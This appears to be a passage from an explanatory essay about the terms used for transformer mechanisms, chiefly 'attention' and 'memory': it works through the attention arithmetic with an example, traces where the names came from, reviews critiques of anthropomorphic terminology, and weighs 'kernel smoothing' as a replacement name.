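# Neutral names for transformer mechanisms: proposals, benefits and costs

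## What do the mechanisms do, and how did they get their names?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Most use the transformer, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Some of the transformer's parts have names from psychology. Its central operation is called "attention", and "memory" can mean at least four different things in and around a model. Some researchers would like plainer names that do not suggest a mind. Others worry that new names would confuse readers who know the old ones, or hide real similarities between these systems and minds. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the parts do, and the arithmetic is short enough to go through in full.

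### One layer of a transformer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models*, Breeden (2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un", "happi" and "ness", and puts a typical vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers. The basic model of 2017 used 512 numbers per token, and Breeden gives 1,000 to 10,000 as typical now. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. *A History of Large Language Models* gives the example of a model trained on a sentence about a cat walking on the sidewalk. The model can also give a sensible probability to the same sentence about a dog, because the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are close together.

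"Bank" means one thing next to "money" and another next to "river", and one fixed vector per token cannot represent both meanings well. The network therefore uses the other tokens to revise each token's vector, and repeats this in a stack of layers.

*Transformers*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on computer vision, describes each layer as mixing tokens through a weighted sum and then modifying each token on its own. Attention does the mixing, and it is the only step at which information passes from one position in the text to another. A feed-forward network then modifies each token by multiplying its vector by a matrix, setting every negative result to zero, and multiplying by a second matrix. In the 2017 model, the first matrix expands 512 numbers to 2,048 and the second brings them back to 512. Every position in a layer goes through the same two matrices. The network needs a nonlinear step,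 such as setting negatives to zero, because any number of linear steps in a row is equivalent to a single linear step.

After each operation, the network adds the result to the input vector and rescales the sum, so a layer adjusts a vector more than it replaces it. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so Vaswani and colleagues added a vector encoding position to each token's vector. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

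### The attention formula

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the mixing step in one line:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The letters Q, K and V stand for tables of queries, keys and values, each with one row per token. The network multiplies each token's current vector by three different matrices, whose entries come from training, to produce the token's query, key and value vectors.

The ᵀ means that the rows of K become columns, which allows Q to be multiplied by it. The product QKᵀ is a grid of scores. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) explains that the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the i-th query and the j-th key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

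The number d is the length of each query and key, 64 in the basic 2017 model. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 entries a typical score is around 8 in size before the division and around 1 after it. Large scores make training harder because they push the next step, the softmax, into a region where small changes to the matrices barely change the output, and training works by following the effects of small changes. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled scores did badly with long vectors, and this is still the standard explanation.

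Softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, called attention weights. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total. Multiplying the attention weights by V then gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each token.

The word "weights" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets, including the entries of the three matrices. The network computes attention weights anew for each input.

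Breeden gives two reasons for using three vectors per token instead of one. First, a dot product is symmetric, so with a single vector per token "cat" would have to matter to "sat" exactly as much as "sat" matters to "cat". Second, the features that make a token relevant may differ from those worth passing on. "Cat" matters to "sat" because it is a noun in the subject position, but the useful information to pass on is that the subject is a small domestic animal. Separate keys and values let the model learn these two sets of features independently.

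### A worked example

Suppose the network is updating "sat" in the three-token text "the cat sat". The query and key vectors have four entries each, so √d is 2. The dot products of the query for "sat" with the three keys are 4 for "cat", 2 for "sat" and 0 for "the". Dividing by 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. To keep the sums short, each value is a single number: 10 for "cat", 4 for "sat" and 0 for "the".

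| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.65 |
| sat | 1 | 2.718 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.98 |
| the | 0 | 1.000 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 11.107 | 1.00 | | 7.63 |

The output is about 7.63. (Rounding the weights to two places before multiplying gives 7.66.) In a real model the values are vectors, and the same three weights apply to every entry.

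"The" has the lowest score but still gets 9 per cent of the weight, and it adds nothing to the sum only because its value is zero. Softmax never gives a finite score a weight of exactly zero, so every available token has some share in the average. When a model generates text, a position must not draw on tokens that come after it, so the designers use a mask that sets those tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If "the" were masked out, the other two weights would rise to about 0.73 and 0.27 and the output to 8.39. Without the scaling, the three scores would be 4, 2 and 0, "cat" would get 87 per cent of the weight, and the output would be 9.14.

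A transformer layer runs this calculation several times side by side, and each copy, called a "head", has its own three matrices. The basic 2017 model had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers; the network joins the eight results into one vector of 512 and multiplies it by a further matrix. Several heads help because a single average blurs together whatever goes into it. Vaswani and colleagues tested different numbers of heads on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a scale that compares a machine's output with human translations. The model scored 24.9 with one head, 25.8 with eight or sixteen, and 25.4 with thirty-two. They also plotted the weights of individual heads and found two in the fifth layer that, when updating "its", concentrated their weights sharply on a few words, apparently the ones that settle what "its" refers to.

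### Four things called memory

If a chatbot gives the right name for a user's dog, people will say that it remembered. The name could have got into the answer in several quite different ways.

The user may have typed the name a few minutes earlier. In that case it is still in the context window, the stretch of text a model can take as input at one time, and attention can draw on it directly. The window has a maximum length, and text beyond it has no effect. *A History of Large Language Models* illustrates this with a two-word window and the sentence "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things". When the model predicts the word after "depends", its input is "freedom depends", without "intellectual". More generally, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, classes these models as finite-order Markov models, processes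 in which the next step depends only on a fixed number of steps before it.

The key-value cache speeds up text generation. A model that writes one token at a time would, in the simplest program, recompute the keys and values of all the earlier tokens at every step. Because the mask prevents earlier tokens from drawing on later ones, their keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software can store them. At the sizes of the basic 2017 model, a decoder with six layers would store 6 × 2 × 512 = 6,144 numbers for each token. If the software deleted the cache, the computer would recalculate the same vectors from the text in the window, and the chatbot would still give the dog's name, but later.

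If the dog belongs to a head of state, the program may be able to give its name even if the user never mentioned it, because the name was in the training text. That information is now in the trained weights, spread over numbers that are also used for other things. The program does not keep the training text for reference, and Shalizi notes that the weights take up much less space than the text would. The weights are the same for every user of a given model, and an ordinary conversation does not change them.

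The user may instead have mentioned the dog last month, in another conversation. Some chatbot products save notes or old messages in ordinary computer storage, outside the network, and insert them into the context window later. The network then processes the inserted words like any other tokens. If someone deletes the note, the chatbot can no longer retrieve the dog's name from it, though the model hasn't changed.

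The word "memory" can therefore mean an input limit, a time-saving store of intermediate results, the product of training, or a file of saved text. A user who wants a chatbot to forget something has to know which of these holds it. The 2017 paper uses the word in other ways too. It mentions the limits of computer memory, an older network design called "long short-term memory", and another family of designs called "memory networks". It also uses "memory keys and values" for the keys and values that the part of the network producing the translation gets from the part that processed the source sentence.

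### Where the names came from

The term "attention" came to the transformer from machine translation. In early neural translation systems, an encoder turned the source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their model kept one vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it scored each vector against the decoder's current state, used a softmax to turn the scores into weights, and took the weighted average of the vectors.

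This is nearly the transformer's calculation, with two differences. A small neural network computed the scores, where the transformer uses a dot product, and the same source vector was used for both scoring and averaging, where the transformer uses separate key and value vectors. The method worked well on long sentences. The older kind of model translated "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" into French words meaning "based on his state of health", while the new one kept the original meaning. The 2014 paper cites a precedent by Alex Graves, who in 2013 had used a similar weighted alignment to generate handwriting, though his could only move forward through the text.

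Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio rarely used the word "attention" to describe their method. They called their model RNNsearch, after the recurrent neural network (RNN), a design that processes a sentence one word at a time. They called the vectors for the source words "annotations", the weights "annotation weights", the scoring network an "alignment model", and the whole procedure a "soft search". Translation researchers already used "alignment" to mean matching the words of a sentence with the words of its translation.

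Bahdanau later recalled that "attention" was added only towards the end of the writing, in the conclusion. In the first version of the paper, dated 1 September 2014, the model is called RNNsearch throughout, and "attention" occurs three times in the main text, all in one passage of the section on the decoder. Turing Post, a newsletter that looked into the matter after a post by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, counted the same three. The closest term in the conclusion is the verb "focus", in a remark that the model can now confine itself to whatever is relevant to the next word of the translation. Bahdanau therefore seems to have misremembered where the word was added. The published text can't prove when it was added, but its absence from the title, abstract and conclusion suggests that it was added late.

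Three years later, the word appeared in the title of *Attention Is All You Need*. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that attention mechanisms were by then integral to the best systems for tasks such as translation. Their own contribution was to drop the recurrent network and keep the attention. They also used the verb freely, writing that positions "attend to" other positions. Karpathy observed in his post that their paper gets about a hundred times more notice than the one that introduced the mechanism. People now use the psychological comparison in teaching, too. *Transformers* introduces the operation by describing how human eyes flick to the parts of a scene that stand out, then asks whether a neural network could do the same.

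The same chapter traces "query", "key" and "value" to databases, where a query that matches a key retrieves the value stored with it, and Breeden gives the same origin. Shalizi says that, as far as he can tell, the terms treat attention as a continuous version of an associative array, a data structure that looks up values by their keys. These are later readers' explanations, since Vaswani and colleagues define the three terms but do not say why they chose them. The database origin is plausible, but attention only loosely resembles a database lookup, which returns the matching record or nothing. In the example above, a lookup would have returned 10, the value for "cat", whereas attention returned 7.63.

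The origin of "head" is even less certain. The 2017 paper introduces the term in passing, in the phrase "parallel attention layers, or heads". Shalizi believes it comes from the read/write head of a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, but says he should check. Engineers also call an output branch of a network a "head", so the term could have come from there instead.

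However they arose, the terms are now well established. An appendix to *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) defines attention with the same sentence that Vaswani and colleagues used nine years earlier, including the terms "query", "keys" and "values".

### What a neutral name is for

A neutral name is meant to describe what a mechanism does without suggesting a mental faculty. Breeden, who came to language models from statistics and linguistics, wanted a terminology that was "functional rather than anthropomorphized and anecdotal". He had found the existing jargon a barrier, and had much more trouble with "query", "key" and "value" than with "attention". A borrowed name can evidently mislead even when it doesn't refer to a mental faculty, and removing psychological language from a term does not by itself make the term clear.

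People who want neutral names think a newcomer should be able to guess from the name roughly what the arithmetic does. They also want different names for mechanisms that work differently, whereas "memory" covers several of these. Finally, the name should leave open whether the system has anything like the faculty in question, so a term chosen to suggest that nothing mental could be going on would be no more neutral than "attention". These requirements go beyond the computer scientist Drew McDermott's older complaint about "wishful mnemonics", program labels that name the ability programmers hope to have built, because a label can avoid wishful thinking and still be obscure.

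A name can describe a mechanism's arithmetic, as "weighted average" does in the example, or its role in the whole system, as "bringing in information from relevant tokens" does. The second is a functional description, which already goes beyond the arithmetic. The proposed replacements for "attention", such as "kernel smoothing" and "token mixing", stay close to the arithmetic. At either level, a good name should lead a reader to expect a blend like 7.63 from the values 10, 4 and 0, and not to suppose that the network picked out "cat" and ignored the rest.

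## Why do some people want neutral names?

People object to "attention" and "memory" as technical terms for different reasons. Some say that using these terms assumes something nobody has shown. Others couldn't understand the terms, think they help companies oversell products, or dislike how easily a speaker can switch between their meanings. A new word can resolve one of these complaints without resolving the others.

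### Names that assume what should be shown

The oldest of the complaints comes from McDermott (1976), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A program runs the same way whatever names programmers give its parts, and AI researchers of the time chose names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott wrote that someone who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*), meaning that the programmer is assuming what the program should demonstrate. He thought the programmer was the person most likely to be fooled by such a name.

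As a remedy, he proposed that the programmer rename the loop G0034, a label with no meaning, and see whether they can still convince themselves or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding. Renaming the loop doesn't change what the program does, so any conviction lost with the old name must have come from the name.

"Until proven innocent" means that whoever chose the name has the burden of proof. A programmer who shows that G0034 implements some part of understanding is then justified in using the word. People will disagree about how much evidence that takes. Someone who thinks understanding is a matter of performance will accept the name sooner than someone who thinks it requires something more.

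McDermott also objected to labels that weren't psychological. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in an online summary with the same title as the paper, notes that he spent three pages on "is a", a label for links such as the one between "canary" and "bird" in a program's store of facts. He wasn't accusing AI workers of dishonesty. He admitted to making the same mistakes himself and ended by calling most AI workers responsible people who do good work despite the pitfalls.

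The argument in the paper that introduced "attention" depends little on the word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio based it on the quality of the translations, so the results would stand if the word were deleted. The name causes problems when somebody uses it as evidence, for instance by arguing that a model can concentrate because it has attention.

In *On anthropomorphism in science*, a 1985 talk to philosophers, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra claimed that any analogy between a person and a thing is negligible beside the differences. He argued that once people describe a thing in human terms, they can't control which human connotations come with the description, and most of those don't fit. He illustrated this with a deliberately simplified history of physics, in which stones fall because they want to reach the centre of the earth, and heavier stones fall faster because they are more eager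 to get there. Galileo then finds that heavier stones fall no faster, so people conclude that heavier stones must also be lazier. An explanation that can be made to fit any result predicts nothing. "The model attended to 'cat' because 'cat' was relevant" has the same fault if the only sign of relevance is the high attention weight.

Dijkstra's argument is weakest in its use of "any", which rules out every useful analogy in advance, for all machines. McDermott's version lets us judge by the evidence. One of Dijkstra's own stories also gives a reason to doubt that renaming will help much. He and about a hundred scientists once watched a film of an amoeba dividing. The two halves pulled at the thread between them, and when it broke the whole room sighed with relief. The movement was enough to cause this reaction, though nobody had given the amoebae a psychological label. Fluent text may well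 have the same effect on people, whatever engineers call the parts of the network that produced it.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes three ways in which research papers misuse words. The first is the suggestive definition, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises as coining a technical term whose everyday meaning carries implications that have not been formally justified. The second is overloading, or giving a new sense to a word that already has a technical one. The third is the "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs together several meanings. Minsky's examples include "attention", "consciousness" and "emotion", and he thought the processes covered by such a word may not share "a single cause or origin".

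The transformer's "attention" arguably fits all three descriptions. Minsky's point also complicates McDermott's test, because if human attention is several processes under one word, nobody can show that a program has "it" without first saying which process they mean. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that suitcase words are useful in ordinary speech and as names for aspirations, but they object when a technical argument depends on one.

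Mitchell extends the complaint from programs to the tests that researchers run on them. Her examples include the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". By 2021 the best machines had beaten the human scores on such tests, and there were headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the abilities they were named after, and a system could sometimes do well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. A wishful name is probably more harmful on a test than on a component, because readers rely on the name to interpret the score.

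Mitchell argues that even if scientists use these words as shorthand, knowing that their programs don't read or think as people do, the words mislead the public and journalists and can unconsciously shape experts' own views. The headlines make the first claim easy to believe. For the second, she quotes experts such as the lead researcher on AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, who described what the program "thought" about its chances of winning. These quotations show that experts talk this way, but not that it changed anybody's judgement. Mitchell was also writing about much weaker systems than today's, and under McDermott's rule a name that was premature in 2021 could become defensible later.

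### Names that keep readers out

Shalizi had been reading about neural networks and programming them since the early 1990s. He read *Attention Is All You Need* carefully several times, and then several tutorials. He could follow the mathematics but was "quite unable to grasp" what attention was for. Lecture notes by the computer scientist Percy Liang finally helped him see that it was a kind of kernel smoothing, which statisticians had used for decades. Breeden had a similar experience.

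Shalizi couldn't tell what the operation did, but he never came to believe that the network had a mental faculty, which is the mistake that bothered McDermott. Calling it G0034 would not have helped Shalizi. Liang's notes helped by connecting the operation to something he already knew, so good teaching can sometimes clear up this kind of confusion without any renaming.

How helpful a name is also depends on the reader. Shalizi says his training was unusual and doubts that his preferred description would help many other people. A name borrowed from statistics would help statisticians but might confuse linguists. Shalizi and Breeden both know statistics, and their two reports show that capable people can fail to understand the standard terms, but not how often this happens.

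Psychologists who read "attention" in the sense used in their own field may misunderstand a paper on transformers without noticing. *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) says that in brain and cognitive science, the word refers broadly to processes that prioritise the signals relevant to guiding adaptive behaviour in the current context. Specialists usually add a qualifier, such as "spatial", "feature-based" or "temporal".

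### Names that sell products and hide people

Rehak argues in *The Language Labyrinth* (2021) that terms like "learning" and "recognition" do no harm among specialists, who treat them as technical vocabulary. Problems arise when the terms reach people who don't know the terms' limits. He warns that officials who believe a program can really "understand" a case may use it to decide on social benefits or judge court cases, and that companies will be eager to sell it to them.

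Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, put more of the blame on the companies that sell AI. They argue that these companies routinely describe their systems as human-like, and that the media have largely let them choose the vocabulary. They say this oversells products that are likely to disappoint and encourages misplaced trust. They also cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, which gives companies little commercial reason to explain how their products work. Their list of suspect words includes "ignore", because only something that could pay attention can ignore anything.

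John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", gave two reasons for the name. Floridi and Nobre, who call it a marketing move, quote him saying that he was trying to raise money for a summer study in 1956. His other reason was that a more sober name had misled people about his goal. A few years earlier, he and Claude Shannon had collected papers under the title "Automata Studies", because Shannon found "artificial intelligence" too flashy. To McCarthy's disappointment, the papers were about automata and very few had anything to do with his actual goal, so he decided to stop flying "any false flags".

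Bender and Inie also object that some wording obscures who is responsible. Sentences such as "ChatGPT helps the students" present the software as the agent and leave out the people who built it or chose to use it. New nouns won't fix this. Suppose a hospital's chatbot leaves a patient's allergy out of a summary. "The allergy fell outside the context window" describes the fault better than "The model forgot the allergy", but neither sentence mentions the hospital or the supplier. To include them, a writer has to say that the supplier sold a system with a limited window and the hospital used it without checking the length of its records. Bender and Inie therefore want writers to describe what people use a system to do, which requires changing the whole sentence.

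This complaint applies more to "memory" than to "attention", because companies can advertise a chatbot's memory, while a person can buy and use a chatbot without encountering the word "attention".

### Two meanings at once

Many ordinary words are polysemous, which means they have several related meanings. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) say this is usually innocent but strategic when the ambiguity gives the speaker an advantage. They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a practice they find throughout AI. A speaker uses a word with a narrow technical definition to evoke its richer familiar meaning, and can retreat to the narrow one if anyone objects.

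One of their examples is "chain-of-thought" prompting, a technique that gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the paper that popularised it, Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but the title says that the technique "elicits reasoning". Someone who reads only the title comes away with the stronger claim, and a critic of that claim can be pointed to the caveat.

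Companies can use the word "memory" in the same way. LaCroix and colleagues quote Google's description of AI agents that "show reasoning, planning, and memory". A customer might picture an assistant that knows them as a colleague would. If someone objected, a company could answer that "memory" only means saved text that software inserts into the context window, which would be true for some products.

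Ambiguity can be "strategic" without any intention to deceive. The word here refers to the foreseeable effects of an ambiguous term on a mixed audience and the incentives that reward its use. A researcher can sincerely mean the thin definition and still benefit when a journalist or funder hears the rich one. LaCroix and colleagues compare this with political phrases such as "inner city", which people can repeat without knowing the coded message they carry for others. They still hold the people who introduce such terms responsible because the misreading is predictable, and they don't think scare quotes or a footnote are enough to meet that responsibility.

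Leaving intent out of the definition makes the charge easier to bring, perhaps too easy. Most sciences borrow everyday words (Rehak's example is "work" in physics), and anyone who uses a borrowed word can retreat to its technical meaning when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues distinguish the harmful cases by an asymmetry, in which some audiences come away with a false impression that the speakers can still disown. Whether "attention" meets this condition depends on what audiences take the word to mean, which quotations from headlines and company websites can't establish.

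The word's worldwide audience was also hard to foresee when it was used in passing in a paper for translation researchers. LaCroix and colleagues themselves say that until the 1990s such language circulated mostly among experts who knew its limits. The charge is therefore more plausible against people who now use "attention" in front of a general audience without explaining it.

### From "it has attention" to "it has part of a mind"

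The slide between meanings is easiest to see in a short argument:

1. A transformer has attention.
2. Attention is part of a mind.
3. Therefore a transformer has part of a mind.

Premise 1 is true if "attention" means the operation in the formula, and Premise 2 is plausible if "attention" means the faculty that psychologists study. But the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both premises.

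If "attention" means the operation in both premises, premise 2 means that taking a weighted average, with weights computed from the input, is part of a mind. A spreadsheet can do that with the values 10, 4 and 0, and few people would say that the spreadsheet has part of a mind. If "attention" means the psychological faculty in both premises, premise 1 means that a transformer prioritises signals in order to guide adaptive behaviour. That may be true in some sense, but the operation's name isn't evidence for it. Either way, one premise still needs support.

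Nobody assumes that a riverbank works like a financial bank, because the two meanings of "bank" are too far apart. Floridi and Nobre say that "attention" may likewise have unrelated meanings. I find that hard to reconcile with their worry about the word's seductive power, which depends on readers seeing some resemblance between the meanings.

Transformer attention only partly resembles human attention. Shalizi points to two differences. Human attention is selective, whereas the softmax gives some weight to every available vector. What a person attends to also depends on their internal state, whereas the transformer's weights depend only on similarity between vectors. Neither difference is quite that sharp. A weight can be too small to matter in practice, and Vaswani and colleagues found heads that concentrated on a few words. The query also comes from a vector that earlier layers have revised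 using the surrounding text, so the weights do depend on the current state of the computation, though nothing in the formula corresponds to hunger or a purpose. Floridi and Nobre dismiss the similarities as "superficial and negligible", but they compare only brief definitions of the two terms, which is too little to settle the matter.

This argument is bad, but its conclusion could still be true. Someone could repair the argument by showing that the operation plays the same role in a transformer that attention plays in a mind, which would take evidence about the whole system. Even then the conclusion would be modest. A camera and an eye both have a lens, but it doesn't follow that the camera sees. The reverse argument, that a transformer only computes weighted averages and so can't have anything like attention, also has a gap, because describing the arithmetic doesn't settle what role it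 plays.

### Four tests for a replacement

These complaints suggest four tests for any proposed name.

A name for a mechanism should imply only what people have shown to be true of it. McDermott made this demand, and it applies to non-mental words too. For example, "lookup" would be an inaccurate name for attention, because attention returns a blend of values.

A name should keep the distinctions that readers need. "Memory" doesn't, since it covers both the trained weights and a file of saved notes. Neutral names can also be too broad. In a passage quoted by Floridi and Nobre, McCarthy recalled that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried calling their field "complex information processing". He thought the term was certainly neutral, but it didn't identify the field, because anyone could say that their information was complex too.

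A neutral name should not introduce a new misleading picture. Dijkstra's warning about stray connotations applies to words borrowed from databases, such as "query" and "key", as much as to words normally used for people. A replacement with a glamorous everyday meaning would also give speakers a new ambiguity to exploit.

Finally, people have to be able to use it. They need to remember the name, say it aloud and connect it with what others have written. G0034 implies nothing false and suggests no picture, but a textbook full of such labels would be unreadable. (McDermott proposed it as a check on the programmer's reasoning, so this is no criticism of him.)

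The tests can conflict, since a name that preserves every distinction may be too long to use. They don't depend on whether a word comes from psychology, so they can be applied to "attention" too. A name that passes one test may also fail another. "Weighted average" is accurate, but the rescaling step in a transformer layer can also involve averages, so a reader can't tell from the phrase alone which operation it means.

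## What could "attention" be called instead?

Most proposed replacements for "attention" start from the weighted average and add something, such as the statistical method it belongs to or a picture of information moving between tokens. Shalizi, a statistician, wanted a name that connected the operation to a method he already knew, while engineers building networks without attention needed a word for whatever replaced it.

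### Kernel smoothing

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the temperature in a village with no weather station, and has readings of 10, 4 and 0 degrees from three stations elsewhere. She could copy the reading from the nearest station or take a plain average of all three. In 1964, E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a weighted average in which nearer points count for more:

estimate at x = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

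Here x is the village, the xᵢ are the stations, the yᵢ are their readings, and Σ means "add up over all the stations". K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. Dividing by the total of the kernel values makes the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this Nadaraya-Watson estimation, or kernel smoothing. If K is 7.389, 2.718 and 1 for the three stations, the estimate is 7.63 degrees. The output for "sat" in the basic example is also 7.63, because the calculation is the same.

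| Kernel smoothing | Attention | In "the cat sat" |
|---|---|---|
| New point, x | Query | Query for "sat" |
| Known points, xᵢ | Keys | Keys for "cat", "sat" and "the" |
| Known outcomes, yᵢ | Values | 10, 4 and 0 |
| Kernel, K(x, xᵢ) | e to the power of the scaled dot product | 7.389, 2.718 and 1 |
| Total of the kernel values | Total that softmax divides by | 11.107 |
| Estimate | Output | 7.63 |

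Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) defined attention as a kernel smoother in *Transformer Dissection*. Shalizi made the same connection himself in 2023, found their paper afterwards, and believes they were the first to publish it. Their definition has three main parts: a filter that decides which tokens are available (the job of the mask), a kernel that scores them, and a function that produces the values. Researchers can then vary one part at a time. In the paper's tests on translation and text prediction, the models did better when the values left out information about position.

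The name is now used in teaching. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a 2026 text for economists, calls the attention layer a "data-dependent, learnable kernel smoother". The word "learnable" adds important information that "kernel smoothing" alone leaves out. The forecaster knows the distances in advance. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that ordinary Nadaraya-Watson regression also uses a geometric distance, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity from the outcomes it is meant to predict. Training can therefore make the query for "it" match the key for "cat", though the two words have little in common.

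Whether attention is exactly kernel smoothing depends on the definition of a kernel. One common definition requires a kernel to be symmetric, so that "cat" is as similar to "sat" as "sat" is to "cat". Attention isn't symmetric in this way because it uses separate query and key matrices. Tsai and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the word more loosely, and *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that attention can learn any of the asymmetric, "indefinite" kernels that the stricter definition excludes.

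Shalizi requires only that K is never negative and is largest when the two points are the same. Attention can fail the second condition because a dot product depends on the vectors' lengths and directions. In *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, Goulet Coulombe (2025) separates these two influences in the dot products he finds inside ordinary regression, where a score can be high because two vectors are well aligned or because one of them is long. If the key for "cat" were twice as long but pointed the same way, its score would rise from 2 to 4 and its weight from 0.67 to 0.94.

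This problem goes away if the network first rescales all queries and keys to the same length. The dot product then depends only on the distance between them, and *Local Linear Attention* (2025) shows that attention becomes exactly Nadaraya-Watson regression with a bell-shaped kernel. Without that step, people disagree about how close the match is. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) calls a single head "algebraically identical" to the estimator. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues say in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) that standard transformers do not explicitly implement it, and they prefer a design in which the query and the key are the same vector. Both papers can be right, because the first accepts any exponential of a dot product as a kernel, while Santos and colleagues want queries and keys to be points of the same kind.

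A statistical name doesn't guarantee clear thinking either. A kernel's bandwidth sets how widely it spreads the weight, and these two papers reach opposite conclusions about how bandwidth depends on key length. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* states that longer keys concentrate the weight, while Santos and colleagues state that bandwidth grows with key length. The example supports Santos and colleagues. With dot products of 4, 2 and 0, dividing by 2 (for keys with four entries) gives "cat" a weight of 0.67, while dividing by 8 (for keys with 64 entries) gives it 0.42.

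"Smoothing" suggests a purpose that the operation may not have. The forecaster's readings are measurements, which she uses to estimate an actual temperature. The values in a transformer are numbers that the network has computed, and there is no true value for "sat" that 7.63 approximates.

The everyday sense of "smoothing", flattening out differences, fits better. Abdullaev and Nguyen, mathematicians at the National University of Singapore, note that the attention weights lose much of their capacity to represent information from layer to layer. They borrow a remedy from statistics called "twicing", which smooths whatever the first round of smoothing left out and adds the result back. Someone who knew the operation only as "attention" would have had less reason to look for a remedy in statistics.

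"Kernel" is also ambiguous within machine learning. Engineers who work with images use it for the small grid of numbers that a convolutional network slides across a picture, and Santos and colleagues need a footnote to explain which of two further senses they intend. "Kernel smoothing" is still probably the most useful of the proposed names for a statistician, but other readers would have to learn a statistical method first.

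The name "kernel smoothing" can also sound like a put-down, as if the model did nothing more. Shalizi rejects that reading, noting that many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like the results of modern language models.

### Does "attention" fit anyway?

Shalizi calls the old name "at best a joke". He objects that every item gets some weight and that only similarity counts. Changing the numbers in the example shows how strong these two objections are.

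If the scores are 10, 5 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the weights become about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. With the same values as before, the output is 9.96, so for most purposes the operation has selected "cat".

Small weights matter more in long texts, because they add up. If one token has a score of 10 and 100,000 others have a score of 0, the others together get 82 per cent of the weight and the matching token gets 18 per cent. Santos and colleagues discuss this problem under the name "attention dispersion". The network can overcome it with a bigger gap between the scores: if the matching token scored 20, it would get more than 99.9 per cent. So softmax can be highly selective, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

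Designers can also get weights of exactly zero by replacing softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from every score and turns any negative results into zeros. The threshold is set so that the remaining weights add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1, the weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the output is exactly 10. Santos and colleagues prove that, with queries and keys of equal length, sparsemax is also a form of kernel regression, with a kernel that falls to zero beyond a certain distance. In their experiments, kernels of this kind performed competitively on language modelling. Kernel smoothing can therefore be completely selective, so the name doesn't show that an operation lacks selectivity.

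The claim that only similarity counts is incomplete, because earlier layers have already revised the vector for "sat". Suppose a different earlier sentence had changed that vector so that the scores for "cat", "sat" and "the" were 0, 1 and 2. With the same three values, the output would be 1.88 instead of 7.63.

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) built a version close to what Shalizi describes. They computed queries and keys from the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, so nothing the network computed later could change the attention weights. They trained models of about 500 million parameters and tested them on seven language-understanding tasks. This version and three other simplified ones kept over 92 per cent of the average accuracy of standard attention. Guessing would score 39.9 per cent on the same tasks, which makes that result less impressive.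 Still, these models could apparently do without much of the state-dependence that the objection overlooks.

The technical sense of "attention" certainly implies little, though neither objection settles whether the operation deserves its name. Goulet Coulombe shows that the predictions of ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line to data, can be rewritten as the output of a restricted attention module. New cases supply the queries, past cases the keys and past outcomes the values. He even writes that observations closer to the target get more "attention".

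### Influence weights

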